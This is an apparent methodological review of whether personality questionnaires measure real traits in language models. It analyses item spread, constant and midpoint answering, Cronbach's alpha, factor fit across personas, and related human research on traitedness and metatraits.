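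The same criterion fails if the model always gives the less emphatic answer "moderately accurate". Its scored answers are then 4 and 2 instead of 5 and 1, which halves the spread. On Johnson's inventory, its spreads range from 0.87 to 1.00, while the human averages range from 0.99 to 1.06. Its spreads differ from the human ones by 0.09 on average, which is nearly as small as Alpaca's gap of 0.07 and about half of T0++'s 0.19.

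A program that answers B to every question would meet the standard of matching the human spread about as well as the best model in the study. It fails the requirement that the score be away from 3 on openness, where it scores exactly 3.00, and nearly fails it on conscientiousness. On the other three traits it scores 3.50, 2.58 and 3.42. Its extraversion score is further from 3 than the average person's, and Jiang and colleagues set no minimum distance, so the program could count as an extravert.

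Alpaca was not doing this, since always choosing "moderately accurate" would have given it 2.58 for agreeableness, and it scored 3.50. Comparing a model's averages with those that mechanical answering would produce is a quick way to rule out purely constant answers, though a model that only tends to agree will not match any one row exactly.

Consistency measures can also miss constant answering in people. By the formula that Marjanovic and colleagues use, always answering 4 on a balanced 12-item scale gives a spread of 1.04. Their students averaged 0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.18, so this respondent would look like a fairly ordinary student. Psychologists have a separate check, known as the long string approach, for people who pick the same option too many times in a row, but Marjanovic and colleagues consider it ineffective in practice. Constant answering is simpler to detect in a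 language model, because researchers have all the raw answers and can count how often the model chose each option before reverse-scoring any items. Such a count would have clearly shown that BART chose A 120 times.

The human benchmark was also screened in a way that the models were not. Johnson began with 690,863 completed questionnaires and removed 71,713, about 10%, because they were duplicates, showed signs of inattention, had too many gaps or were not consistent enough. Johnson would probably have removed a person who answered as BART did. The average human spread of about 1.03 therefore includes only people who passed a consistency check, and the unscreened average may well be higher.

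### Midpoint answers read as stability

Llama3-8b, Mistral-7b and ChatGPT all answered 3 to every extraversion item when Li and colleagues gave them the BFI, so each scored 3.00 with a spread of 0.00.

ChatGPT did nearly the same on two other traits. It scored 2.88 on neuroticism with a spread of 0.33, so its eight answers must have been seven 3s and one 2. Its agreeableness score of 3.22, with a spread of 0.42, requires seven 3s and two 4s. By this calculation from the published table, ChatGPT gave the midpoint on 22 of the 25 items for these three traits. Answering 3 to every item, regardless of its content, would have produced almost the same scores.

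Li and colleagues interpreted a low spread as stability in ChatGPT's case too. They gave the models the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire about manipulativeness, vanity and callousness, and concluded that ChatGPT had the most stable patterns of the nine models. Its scores were 3.00, 2.89 and 2.88, with spreads of 0.00, 0.31 and 0.33. These figures are consistent with ChatGPT answering 3 to every item except one about vanity and one about callousness. This stable pattern may reflect a habit of declining to take a position, which a developer could easily have trained into a chatbot that people ask about itself.

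A midpoint answer can be sincere. Somebody who enjoys company about as much as solitude might choose 3 for many extraversion items, and a model might choose it because a statement about parties doesn't apply to it. The average is 3 and the spread is the same in both cases, so neither figure can distinguish a moderate respondent from an evasive one. A perfect consistency score is therefore less informative here than an imperfect one would be.

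The opposite pattern also occurs in Li and colleagues' results. When they told Llama3-8b that it was active, assertive, energetic, enthusiastic, outgoing and talkative, it scored 3.50 on extraversion with a spread of 1.94. Eight answers produce those figures only if five are 5s and three are 1s. The BFI has five forward-keyed extraversion items and three reverse-keyed ones. If the researchers flipped the reverse-keyed answers, the model scored the same as a respondent who answered 5 to everything. If they did not, it scored the same as a perfectly consistent extravert. Li and colleagues do not mention flipping, so either reading is possible.

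### Scales keyed in one direction

With only forward-keyed items, p is 1, so √(p(1 − p)) is 0. Every constant answer then gives a spread of 0 and a trait score equal to the chosen option. A model that always answered 5 would score 5.00 with no spread. By Jiang and colleagues' criterion, that is the strongest possible evidence of a trait. With only reverse-keyed items, the spread is also 0, and the score is 6 minus the chosen option.

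Nine of the 30 facets in Johnson's inventory are such scales, with all four items keyed the same way. Anxiety, excitement-seeking, cheerfulness, imagination and self-efficacy are all forward-keyed, while morality, cooperation, modesty and cautiousness are all reverse-keyed. If BART did answer "very accurate" throughout, it scored 5.00 on the first five facets, the maximum for both anxiety and cheerfulness, and 1.00 on the other four. The spread within each facet was then 0, which is perfect consistency.

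Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the spread for whole traits. Their test files include a finer label for each item, but they say they did not use it in the evaluation. Researchers could reasonably want to use those labels, because differences between facets add to the spread. But narrower scales often have less mixed keying, so researchers who gain precision this way can lose the protection against constant answering. They would need to check the key of every facet first.

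### How an extreme average limits the spread

Average and spread are not independent on a scale with ends. A trait score of 5.00 leaves no room for any spread, and in general, for a trait score m,

σ ≤ √((m − 1)(5 − m))

Every scored answer s lies between 1 and 5, so (s − 1)(5 − s) is never negative. Expanding this gives s² ≤ 6s − 5. The mean of the squared answers is therefore at most 6m − 5, where m is the mean score. The variance is the mean of the squares minus m², so it is at most 6m − 5 − m², which equals (m − 1)(5 − m). The variance reaches this limit only when every answer is a 1 or a 5.

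At a trait score of 3, the limit on the standard deviation is 2.00. It falls to 1.73 at a score of 4, to 1.32 at 4.5 and to 0.62 at 4.9. With few items, the true maximum can be lower. *Sidelining the Mean*, by Mestdagh, Pe and colleagues, describes this as a general problem for research on variability in psychology and proposes a measure that corrects for the mean. In the mathematical supplement, Mestdagh (2017) proves that the variance is greatest when at most one answer lies strictly between the two ends of the scale, and gives the exact maximum for any number of answers. Dividing the observed standard deviation by its maximum gives a relative figure between 0 and 1.

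An average near the top of the scale forces the spread to be low. This affects the persona experiments, where Jiang and colleagues describe the induced personalities as generally more stable because their spreads are lower. With the plain-sentence persona, for example, GPT-3.5 averaged 4.96 for conscientiousness. Twenty-four whole-number answers can have that average only if twenty-three are 5s and one is a 4, which gives the reported spread of 0.20, so the spread adds no evidence beyond the average. With the longer conscientious portrait the average was 4.92, and 24 answers with that average cannot have a spread above 0.40. GPT-3.5's spread without a persona was 1.52, so most of the fall to 0.28 with the portrait followed automatically from the rise in the average.

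The limit explains only part of the effect, because the answers became more alike than the higher averages required. For openness, GPT-3.5's spread fell from 91% of the maximum without a persona to 60% with the openness portrait. For extraversion, it fell from 88% to 62%. These drops are smaller than the drops in raw spread, which fell by more than half for openness.

GPT-3.5 averaged 4.96 on the 24 conscientiousness items, 11 of which are forward-keyed. Giving the same answer to every item would produce a trait score between 2.83 and 3.17, and random answers would practically never average 4.96. GPT-3.5 must therefore have responded to what the statements said, so an average this extreme is evidence on its own. An average of 3.5 on the same items would be much weaker evidence, because a random respondent could reach it by luck.

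## Deciding whether low spread is what having a trait means

The argument's main premise remains untested even after mechanical answering is ruled out. Jiang and colleagues assume that a respondent with a stable trait will answer all the items for that trait similarly. Psychologists have been testing almost the same assumption on people since the 1970s and have found only patchy support for it.

### People who have some traits and lack others

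If friendliness is a lasting tendency, people who are friendlier than others in one situation should also be friendlier in the next. Greaner and Penner (1982), in *The Reliability and Validity of Bem and Allen's Measure of Cross-Situational Consistency*, note that correlations between situations were typically 0.30 or less, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In 1974 the psychologists Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen proposed that the correlations were low because they combined people who are friendly or unfriendly by character with people whose friendliness depends on where they are and whom they are with.

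Bem and Allen asked people how friendly and how conscientious they were, and how much each trait varied across situations. They also observed the participants' behaviour and collected ratings from parents and friends. Krahé (1992), in *Personality and Social Psychology*, reports that the measures of friendliness correlated at 0.57 among people who called themselves consistent and at 0.27 among those who called themselves variable. For conscientiousness, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.12.

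The effect proved hard to repeat. In a follow-up covering 16 traits, which Krahé also describes, it was clear for friendliness and conservatism but almost absent for suspiciousness. A 1988 pooled analysis of eight studies found weak support at best. People may be poor judges of their own consistency. When Greaner and Penner asked 362 students twice, ten weeks apart, how much they varied, the two sets of answers correlated at only about 0.4. But those questions were about schoolwork and behaviour in general, so Bem and Allen's questions may have been more reliable.

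If Bem and Allen were even partly right, the human baseline used to judge language models is hard to interpret. The average spread of about 1.03 would combine people who have the trait with people who lack it, so a model with the same spread could belong to either group.

### Item spread as a sign of having a trait

Bem and Allen also tried a measure that did not depend on self-knowledge. *Moderators of Self-Other Agreement* (Biesanz, West and Graziano, 1998) explains that it compared each person's spread across the conscientiousness items with their spread on other scales. People with a low relative spread agreed better with their acquaintances about how conscientious they were. But the measure also depends on which other scales the researcher includes, so a low value may reflect scattered answers on those scales.

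In 1988 Roy Baumeister and Dianne Tice called this idea a "metatrait", which they defined as "the trait of having versus not having a particular trait". They took a small spread across items as the sign of having the trait. On this view, dominance isn't a useful way to describe someone who scores 3.5 on it with widely scattered answers, so it would be wrong to call that person moderately dominant. Other psychologists write of "traitedness", and many treat it as a matter of degree. Either way, the test is close to the one Jiang and colleagues later applied to models.

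If the spread of a person's answers is a sign of a lasting trait, it should stay similar when they retake the test. Baumeister reported in 1991 that people's item spreads showed some stability on retesting, so a large spread reflects more than carelessness on the day.

*Revisiting the stability of variability* (Satterwhite, Fogle and Williams, 1999) measured students' spreads on each of the Big Five with two questionnaires, one a list of adjectives and the other a set of statements. The spreads were again reliable over time within each questionnaire, but students with a small spread on one did not tend to have a small spread on the other. If a small spread on extraversion items meant that a student had the trait of extraversion, the same students should have had small spreads on both. Students with a large spread on one trait also tended to have large spreads on the others, so spread seems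 to reflect, at least in part, a personal style of using the rating scale.

Twin studies can also help show what item spread measures. Hershberger (1995), in *Traits and Metatraits*, analysed 24 traits in 691 pairs of identical and fraternal Swedish twins, some reared together and some apart. The metatraits were generally less reliable and less stable than the traits. About 69% of the genetic variance in a metatrait was shared with the trait itself, and the other 31% was unique to the metatrait. (These are shares of the genetic variance, so they don't measure how heritable item spread is overall.) Hershberger concluded that metatraits add a useful view of personality, and the 31% supports that. However, the large overlap could have arisen for reasons unrelated to traitedness. Extreme averages force the spread down, so genes that push someone's trait score towards an end of the scale will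 also reduce their spread.

### Whether item spread predicts anything

A trait score should predict more about people who have the trait than about people who don't. If low spread means having the trait, students with small spreads should agree better with how people who know them rate them. Biesanz and colleagues tested this in two studies, with 102 and 148 students. The students rated themselves on 39 adjectives for conscientiousness and extraversion on three occasions at least a week apart, and friends and parents rated them too. Students with smaller spreads did not agree better with their friends and parents. The effect of spread was 0.07 for conscientiousness and 0.06 for extraversion, neither distinguishable from zero, and both were in the direction of better agreement for students with larger spreads.

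Other results are more favourable. Thomas Britt reported in 1993 that two traits correlate more strongly among people who are traited on both than among people who are traited on only one. In *Metatraits*, Dwight, Wolf and Golden found that a personality score predicted an objective measure of job performance much better for more traited people. The same was not true of supervisors' ratings, although traitedness itself added to the prediction of those ratings.

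Siem (1998), in *Metatraits and Self‐Schemata*, gave a personality inventory to 389 military recruits and timed their answers. Recruits with less variable answers also tended to respond faster, as Britt had predicted, but the relation was moderate. Quick, uniform answers may mean that a recruit has a clear picture of himself as, say, a sociable person. But he may not be sociable, and Siem did not compare the answers with the recruits' behavior. Even in people, then, the evidence is too mixed to conclude from a small spread that the respondent has the trait.

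### Items that are easier to agree with

One reason for these weak results may be that the raw spread is a poor measure of consistency. Far more people will say that they feel comfortable with others than that they love large parties. Somebody who is somewhat more sociable than average should therefore agree strongly with the first statement and less strongly with the second. Take four forward-keyed extraversion items that become steadily harder to agree with, and two invented respondents:

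| | Answers to the four items | Trait score | Item spread | Spread after subtracting the average person's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 4, 4, 3, 2 | 3.25 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Clara | 5, 5, 4, 3 | 4.25 | 0.83 | 0 |
| David | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 0 | 0.83 |

Clara's answer to every item is exactly one point more extraverted than the average person's. David gives the same answer to every item, even one that most people reject. By raw spread, David is perfectly consistent and Clara is rather inconsistent, but by adjusted spread, Clara is more consistent than David.

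Subtracting the average answers is an easy fix, and some psychologists also divide by how much people differ on each item. Biesanz and colleagues did both before calculating spreads, so item difficulty does not explain why they found no effect.

More elaborate methods use item response theory, a family of statistical models for estimating how likely someone at a given level of a trait is to choose each answer. In *Traitedness and the Assessment of Response Pattern Scalability*, Reise and Waller (1993) used it to calculate an index of how well each person's answers fitted the expected pattern, with data from 1,000 people on 11 personality scales. The index had low split-half reliability, meaning that a person's result on one half of a scale's items poorly predicted their result on the other half. A scale may have too few items to measure one person's consistency well, even when it has enough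 to measure their average. Reise and Waller still thought such indices could be useful if researchers applied them carefully.

LaHuis, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Traitedness With Person Reliability Parameters*, used a model in which a person's trait level can vary from item to item, and estimated how much it varied. They interpreted less variation as higher traitedness, and found some evidence for this interpretation in answers to two established inventories.

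None of these repairs can be applied to language models without further work, because each requires knowing which items are easy. Human averages may not help, since "Know the answers to many questions" is a boast for most people but close to a plain fact for a chatbot.

Jiang and colleagues' standard leaves open whether a model's spread should be as small as possible or close to the human figure. Item difficulty settles this in favor of the human figure. The average human spread already includes the ordinary differences between easy and hard items, so a respondent who has a trait and reads the statements properly should have a raw spread somewhat above 0. T0++'s spread of 0.47 on conscientiousness is therefore no better as evidence of a trait than Alpaca's 0.97, and may be worse.

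### Broad traits with separate parts

Suppose someone keeps a spotless desk and has no ambition. On eight conscientiousness items, four about order and four about striving for success, her scored answers are 5, 5, 5, 5, 2, 2, 2 and 2. Her trait score is 3.5 and her item spread is 1.5, almost the same as the 1.52 that GPT-3.5 produced for conscientiousness without a persona. If a stable personality requires a spread that matches the human average, she doesn't have one for conscientiousness, even though anyone who shared an office with her could describe her accurately.

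A defender of the spread can reply that she has two narrower traits, and that the scorer should have looked for those. When each facet has the same number of items, the variance of all the answers equals the average variance within the facets plus the variance between the facet averages. Here the first part is 0 and the second is 1.5² = 2.25, so all her inconsistency comes from the difference between order and ambition. The same calculation on GPT-3.5's individual answers would show how much of its large spread comes from differences between facets, but the published averages and spreads aren't enough to work this out.

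*Causal Unity of Broader Traits is an Illusion* (Asendorpf, 2016) gives a reason to expect people like her. In this view, broad traits help describe people and predict what they do, but do not explain it, because the causes usually lie closer to the specific things that items ask about. If nothing inside a person corresponds to conscientiousness as a whole, their answers to all 24 items have no common source to keep them at one level.

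We can also recognise the tidy, unambitious person by testing her again. If she gives the same uneven answers next month, the unevenness is characteristic of her. The psychologist Gordon Allport made this point in 1937 about a study that had found little consistency in children's honesty. He wrote that the low correlations proved "only that children are not consistent in the same way". Biesanz and colleagues apply this point to questionnaires, concluding that answers from one sitting cannot show whether people are consistent with themselves.

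They therefore also measured how closely each student's pattern of high and low answers repeated over the three sittings, after subtracting the average pattern. This stability did predict agreement with friends and parents, with combined effects of 0.19 for conscientiousness and 0.18 for extraversion. These effects are modest but clearly above zero, and they survived a correction for item spread. Students with larger spreads also had more stable patterns, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.59. Some of this correlation is built into the measure, since a student who answers everything alike has hardly any pattern to repeat. Still, rejecting respondents for large spreads would exclude many of the students with the most stable patterns.

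The same data are evidence against a sharp line between people who have a trait and people who lack it. If students with unstable patterns lacked the trait, they should have agreed with their acquaintances no better than chance. In three of the four tests they agreed better than chance, though less well than the other students.

### A trait as a stable distribution

William Fleeson's account of traits departs further from the idea that consistency means similar responses. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* describes studies in which people carried small electronic devices for a few weeks and rated several times a day how extraverted, agreeable and so on they were being at that moment. The typical person's behaviour varied about as much as their mood, and more than people's averages differed from one another. Yet people's averages for one week correlated at around 0.9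 with their averages for another. Fleeson concludes that a trait is best understood as a whole distribution of behaviour, which is wide for nearly everyone and has a stable centre that differs between people.

The two findings look contradictory, but a short calculation reconciles them. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites estimates that differences between people account for only 18% to 33% of the variance in momentary behaviour, so two single moments from the same people should correlate at about r = 0.18 to 0.33. For averages over n moments, the standard formula gives

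correlation between averages = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five reports a day for a week make n = 35, and the formula gives 0.88 to 0.95. Averaging largely cancels out momentary ups and downs but preserves the differences between people.

This reverses Jiang and colleagues' argument. They set the average aside and look for agreement among the answers, but for Fleeson the trait is an average that stays stable over time, however much the behaviour around it varies. The two measure slightly different things, because a questionnaire item asks about someone's usual behaviour and the respondent has already done some averaging before answering. But Fleeson's findings remove the simplest reason for expecting uniform answers, the belief that people with a trait behave uniformly.

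A stable average isn't enough to show that a model has a trait either. A program that always picks the first option gets the same trait scores every time without having any traits. Fleeson could assume that participants were reporting on their real lives, and so only had to show that the reports had a stable average.

### Item consistency among the six marks of a trait

Zierahn and colleagues use a longer list of requirements, and small item spreads are relevant to only part of it. They discuss internal consistency under the first requirement, that a trait is something internal. Coherent answers could come from a coherent internal pattern, and they cite several studies that report acceptable consistency in models. One is Jiang and colleagues' study, although its figures for GPT-3.5 do not show acceptable consistency. Against this, Zierahn and colleagues cite work in which answers changed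 with the format of the test, and an argument that the answers may reflect only which words tend to follow which.

The table sets out what item spread from a single test could contribute to each mark, along with their finding about models.

| Mark of a trait | What item spread can contribute | Finding of Zierahn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Internal cause | Some support, if nothing else explains the agreement | Mixed evidence, with many researchers rejecting the claim |
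| Stability over time | Nothing | Too little evidence, and inconclusive |
| Consistency over situations | Very little, since the items mention many situations but the respondent is in only one | Minimal evidence for it, and scores that shift with the prompt |
| Differences between individuals | Nothing until several models are compared | Limited support, because most models share a flattering profile |
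| Relevance to behaviour | Nothing | Mixed evidence |
| Descriptive fit | Whether one number sums up the answers well | Not met in theory or in practice |

On the last mark, Zierahn and colleagues ask whether words invented to describe people suit a language model at all. A small spread shows only that the average is a fair summary of the answers. A model could answer every item about parties with a 4, and "extraverted" might still be a poor description of a program that never meets anyone.

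They conclude that models fully meet none of the six criteria. That includes both criteria judged "inconclusive", which are still open questions, and criteria judged "not met in theory or in practice", which are settled. "Fully" is also a demanding standard. People would struggle to meet it for consistency over situations, given the correlations of 0.30 or less that troubled Bem and Allen. The case against human-like traits in models is strongest where the evidence is negative, as it is on sensitivity to the prompt, and weaker where researchers have not yet done the tests.

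Zierahn and colleagues also allow that models may have lasting characteristics of another kind, such as how strictly they follow instructions. They would require any measure of these to meet the same standards, including retesting and comparison across situations.

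## Choosing who counts as the respondent and which reliability figure to use

Researchers who report good "internal consistency" in language models mean different things by the phrase. Jiang and colleagues used it for a small item spread, which measures how alike one respondent's answers are. Psychologists normally use it for a reliability coefficient such as Cronbach's alpha, which measures how much the items vary together across many respondents. Alpha is high when the people who score above others on one extraversion item also score above them on the rest, even if each person's answers vary from item to item.

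Three invented groups, each answering two items, show how far the two measures can diverge:

| Group | Scored answers of each member | Average item spread | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 and 3, 4 and 2, 3 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 4 and 4, 4 and 3, 3 and 4, 3 and 3 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| C | 4 and 4, 4 and 4, 4 and 4 | 0.00 | None |

Everyone in group A scores two points lower on the second item than on the first, so either answer can be worked out from the other. In group B, each person's two answers are close together, but knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Group C's answers are the most uniform, but alpha can't be calculated for them.

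### How alpha is calculated

For a scale with k items, the formula is

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

All the variances are across respondents. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total is simply the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If the items rise and fall together, the total varies more than that and alpha approaches 1. When every item has the same variance v and the average correlation between items is r, the total has a variance of kv + k(k − 1)rv, and the formula simplifies to

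α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the formula that gave the stability of a week's average behaviour, with items in place of moments.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models personality and risk questionnaires and tasks. When all or nearly all items were keyed the same way, the average correlation between items was 0.61. Ten items with that correlation give an alpha of 6.1/6.49, or about 0.94. Psychologists usually call an alpha of 0.90 or higher excellent, but a shared habit of agreeing can produce one as easily as a shared trait.

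Alpha also rises with the number of items. An average correlation of 0.10 between items gives an alpha of 0.53 with ten items but 0.87 with sixty, so a long questionnaire can have a high alpha even if its items have little in common.

### One respondent or many

If a single model gives identical answers every time it takes the test, each item and the total score have a variance of 0. Calculating alpha then means dividing 0 by 0, which is why group C has no alpha. Sühr and colleagues had this problem when they tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without personas. Most items showed no variation at temperatures of 0, 0.5 or 1.

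More randomness in the model's answers would not solve this problem. If the model answers each item in a fresh conversation, chance variation in one answer is unrelated to chance variation in another. The correlations between items and alpha would therefore both be close to 0, however strong a trait the model had. To calculate a useful alpha, researchers need respondents who differ for some reason other than chance.

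One source of such differences is the models themselves. Meyer and colleagues treated each of their 56 models as one respondent, and Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, did the same with 244 models from 49 families. Meyer and colleagues argue that a model's default behaviour matters most for how people use it, but they write that what counts as an individual model is still an open question. They counted different sizes of the same model as separate respondents because each is a distinct trained system, though these may resemble one another more than unrelated respondents do. An alpha calculated this way describes how the questionnaire performs across a group of models, so it can't show that any particular model has a trait.

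Researchers can also create many respondents from one model by changing the prompt. Sühr and colleagues ask whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary a little, or a population from which each prompt draws a different member. They found no agreement on this among earlier researchers, and tested models both ways.

*Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not* (2024) gets a coefficient from a single respondent by splitting the questionnaire into two sections and correlating their scores. It then adjusts the correlation r to 2r/(1 + r), which is the formula above with k = 2. Sixteen human volunteers averaged 0.69. The researchers accepted five of seven models, including GPT-4, as reliable enough for further analysis. But with one respondent, the correlation has to be calculated across that person's or model's own scores, so it depends on whether high and low scores fall in matching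 places in the two sections. A respondent whose scores are all the same has no coefficient here either.

### A test with 1,250 simulated people

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of simulated respondents. A peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in December 2025. The study covers 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families.

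For each model, the researchers made 1,250 profiles by combining 50 short biographies with five wordings of the instruction and five wordings of the answer scale. One biography describes someone who likes mushroom ravioli, has never met their father and works in an animal shelter. The prompt told the model to respond in a way that matched the description. With each profile, the model answered the 300-item IPIP-NEO, the 44-item BFI and 11 scales measuring related things such as aggression, mood, values and creativity. The researchers presented one item at a time and took the model's most probable answer, so differences between profiles came from the prompts.

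For each trait, they calculated alpha, Guttman's lambda 6 and McDonald's omega, and required all three coefficients to be at least 0.70. Lambda 6 is based on how well the other items predict each item. Omega is based on how far the items reflect a common factor, which is an unobserved quantity that would explain why certain answers go together.

The table gives the alphas for some of the models, with sizes in billions of parameters. The last column gives the correlation between profiles' IPIP-NEO and BFI scores for the same trait, averaged over the five traits.

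| Model | Trained to follow instructions | Alpha, from lowest to highest trait | Correlation between the two inventories |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | No | −0.55 to 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | Yes | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Llama 2 13B | No | 0.00 to 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | Yes | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B | No | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Yes | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.28 |
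| Flan-PaLM 8B | Yes | 0.75 to 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Yes | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 |

Instruction training made the biggest difference to reliability. Reliability generally rose with size among models with that training, but not among the others. We would expect this if the coefficients depend on how well a model follows the instruction to match a biography. When a model mostly ignores the biography, its answers to several items have nothing in common to make them vary together from one profile to the next.

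PaLM 62B's results show why the researchers did not rely on one coefficient. Its omega was 1.00 on every trait and its lambda 6 was at least 0.92, yet its alpha was negative for two traits. This can happen when items depend strongly on one another but some move in the opposite direction after scoring, so their correlations cancel out. Reporting only omega would have made PaLM 62B look like the most reliable model in the study.

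High correlations between the two inventories are better evidence than alpha alone, because the inventories word their items differently. But scores for different traits were also correlated. For GPT-4o, the average correlation between one trait on the IPIP-NEO and a different trait on the BFI was 0.42, ignoring signs. For GPT-3.5 Turbo it was 0.55, and that model failed the researchers' test of whether the inventories kept the traits distinct enough.

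The 11 outside scales gave broadly similar results. In people, conscientiousness correlates with valuing achievement, conformity and security, and it did in Flan-PaLM 540B's profiles too (0.74, 0.73 and 0.59). The larger instruction-trained models generally did best, though not on every scale. These results show that a model connects the traits with the right attitudes, but the same model answered all the questionnaires under the same biographies, and Serapio-García and colleagues recognised that this could inflate the agreement.

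### From questionnaire answers to generated posts

They therefore had four large models write social media posts, and estimated personality from the posts with Apply Magic Sauce, an automated research tool. The team used 2,250 new profiles, combining the 50 biographies with 45 personality descriptions that each set one trait at one of nine levels. A profile for high extraversion, for example, described a character who was energetic, talkative and bold. Questionnaire scores correlated with these estimates at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

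The correlation is strong evidence that the models carried a described personality from one task to another. It is weaker evidence that the questionnaire detected something in the model, because the description was in the prompt both times. The trait level written into the prompt itself predicted GPT-4o's posts well, with correlations from 0.74 for neuroticism to 0.89 for agreeableness. The human figure is also a poor benchmark. Those people were not given personalities to play, and few of them would have been as extreme as the profiles, some of which described their characters as "extremely" high or low on a trait. A wider range of personalities makes a high correlation easier to get.

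### High alpha with the wrong structure

Sühr and colleagues took their personas from the same collection of short self-descriptions but drew a different conclusion. They had Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer the 60-item BFI-2 as 100 different personas, then tested whether the answers had the structure the questionnaire assumes.

They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies in advance which items should reflect which factor, then measures how well that arrangement reproduces the correlations in the data. One measure of fit, the comparative fit index (CFI), should be at least 0.95. The figures for models in this table come from runs in which each persona answered all the items in one conversation.

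| Respondents | Average alpha | CFI with one factor for each trait, tested separately | CFI with all five factors together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.71 (on a different questionnaire) |

Llama 2 had the highest alpha and the worst fit. When the models answered each item in a fresh conversation, their alphas were lower, ranging from 0.70 to 0.90, and the fit was even worse.

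A scale can have a high alpha even if it measures more than one thing. Suppose that 12 items form two clusters of six, that items within a cluster correlate at 0.8, and that items in different clusters are uncorrelated. Of the 66 pairs of items, 30 are within a cluster, so the average correlation is 30 × 0.8/66, or 0.36. Alpha is then 0.87, the same as the human figure in the table, although the scale measures two unrelated things. Interpreting alpha as reliability assumes that all the items reflect one factor equally. Sühr and colleagues conclude that neither alpha nor omega can be interpreted as reliability for their data, which did not fit even the looser model that omega assumes.

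Their broader objection concerns measurement invariance, which means that a test works the same way in different groups. If a person in Boston and a person in San Francisco are equally extraverted, they should have the same chance of giving each answer to an extraversion item. In symbols, F(x | w, v) = F(x | w), where x is the set of answers, w is the trait level, v is the group and F is the probability distribution of the answers. Without measurement invariance, an extraversion score of 3.5 may mean one thing for a person and another for a model.

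Psychologists usually check invariance by fitting the same factor structure to both groups, then requiring more of its details to match at each step. Sühr and colleagues could not get past fitting the structure because it did not fit the models' answers. They also ran an analysis that derives the groupings from the data, and human answers to the BFI-2 separated into five blocks, one for each trait, but no model's answers did. They infer that either the models lack human personality or the test doesn't measure the same thing in them, and that the test is futile in either case.

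The case is stronger for Llama 2 than for GPT-4. With one factor for each trait, GPT-4's answers fitted about as well as people's, and both fell far short of 0.95. If poor fit makes GPT-4's alpha meaningless, it casts doubt on the human alpha too. When the analysis divided each trait into its three facets, the fit for people's answers came much closer to acceptable, at 0.90, while GPT-4's dropped to 0.55. But Sühr and colleagues' version of that analysis required the facets to be unrelated, and a persona that leads GPT-4 to answer as a sociable person may well lead it to answer as an assertive one. A hundred questionnaires is also a small sample for testing a 60-item structure, which can make the fit look worse than it is. GPT-4's answers still fitted the full five-factor structure less well than people's did.

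### Explaining the disagreement

Sühr and colleagues found lower coefficients than Serapio-García and colleagues had reported for PaLM models. They suggested that the IPIP-NEO might suit language models better than the BFI-2, or might be more reliable because it is longer. Alternatively, they suggested, PaLM might be better than the models they tested at simulating a population of human personalities.

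The difference in test length is enough to explain the gap in alpha. The IPIP-NEO has 60 items for each trait and the BFI-2 has 12. Flan-PaLM 540B's alpha of 0.97 for agreeableness implies an average correlation between items of about 0.35, and 12 items with that correlation would have an alpha of 0.87. GPT-4's alpha on the BFI-2 was higher than that. Llama 2-Chat 70B, which both groups tested, averaged 0.89 on the IPIP-NEO and 0.94 or 0.85 on the BFI-2, depending on whether it answered in a single conversation. The groups therefore got similar coefficients from the same model but disagreed about what they mean.

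Length does not show whether the answers fit the five-factor structure. Serapio-García and colleagues considered factor analysis an unsuitable check, partly because their profiles reused the same biographies and so did not vary randomly enough. Each biography appears in 25 profiles, and two of the 50 describe the same widowed photographer in almost the same words, so the 1,250 profiles are far from equivalent to 1,250 independent people. They still ran an exploratory analysis "with great caution". More than 72% of the items grouped with the expected trait for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, compared with less than 45% for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. This gives some support to the idea that certain models simulate people better than others, though even for the best ones up to 28% of the items did not group as they do in people's answers.

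Treating each model as an individual doesn't restore the Big Five structure either. Four of the five traits collapsed into one across Zierahn and colleagues' 244 models, even with items adapted for language models. Those four traits correlated with each other at 0.92 or higher.

### Evidence about the model or about its acting

Even a perfect factor structure across personas would not show whether the personality belonged to the model or to the personas. Suppose GPT-4o had a sociable streak that raised its answer to every extraversion item by one point in every role. Provided that no answer reached the end of the scale, the correlations between items and alpha would not change, because both are based on differences between roles. Yet a tendency that the model shows in every role is the best candidate for a trait of the model itself.

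A version of Flan-PaLM trained on more data never varied its answers to one conscientiousness item and one openness item across all 1,250 profiles. These were its most consistent answers, but the researchers had to remove both items before they could calculate the reliability coefficients.

Alpha here measures how coherently the model turns a description into answers. This takes knowledge of people, because the biographies seldom mention traits directly. There are exceptions, such as a character who is "usually very shy" and another who says that people notice how organised they are. To get high coefficients, a model has to infer from a biography how the character would respond to dozens of statements. Serapio-García and colleagues mostly describe their results in these terms. They call the personality "synthetic", and in *'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, published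 by St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García describes models changing how they "mimic personality depending on the user".

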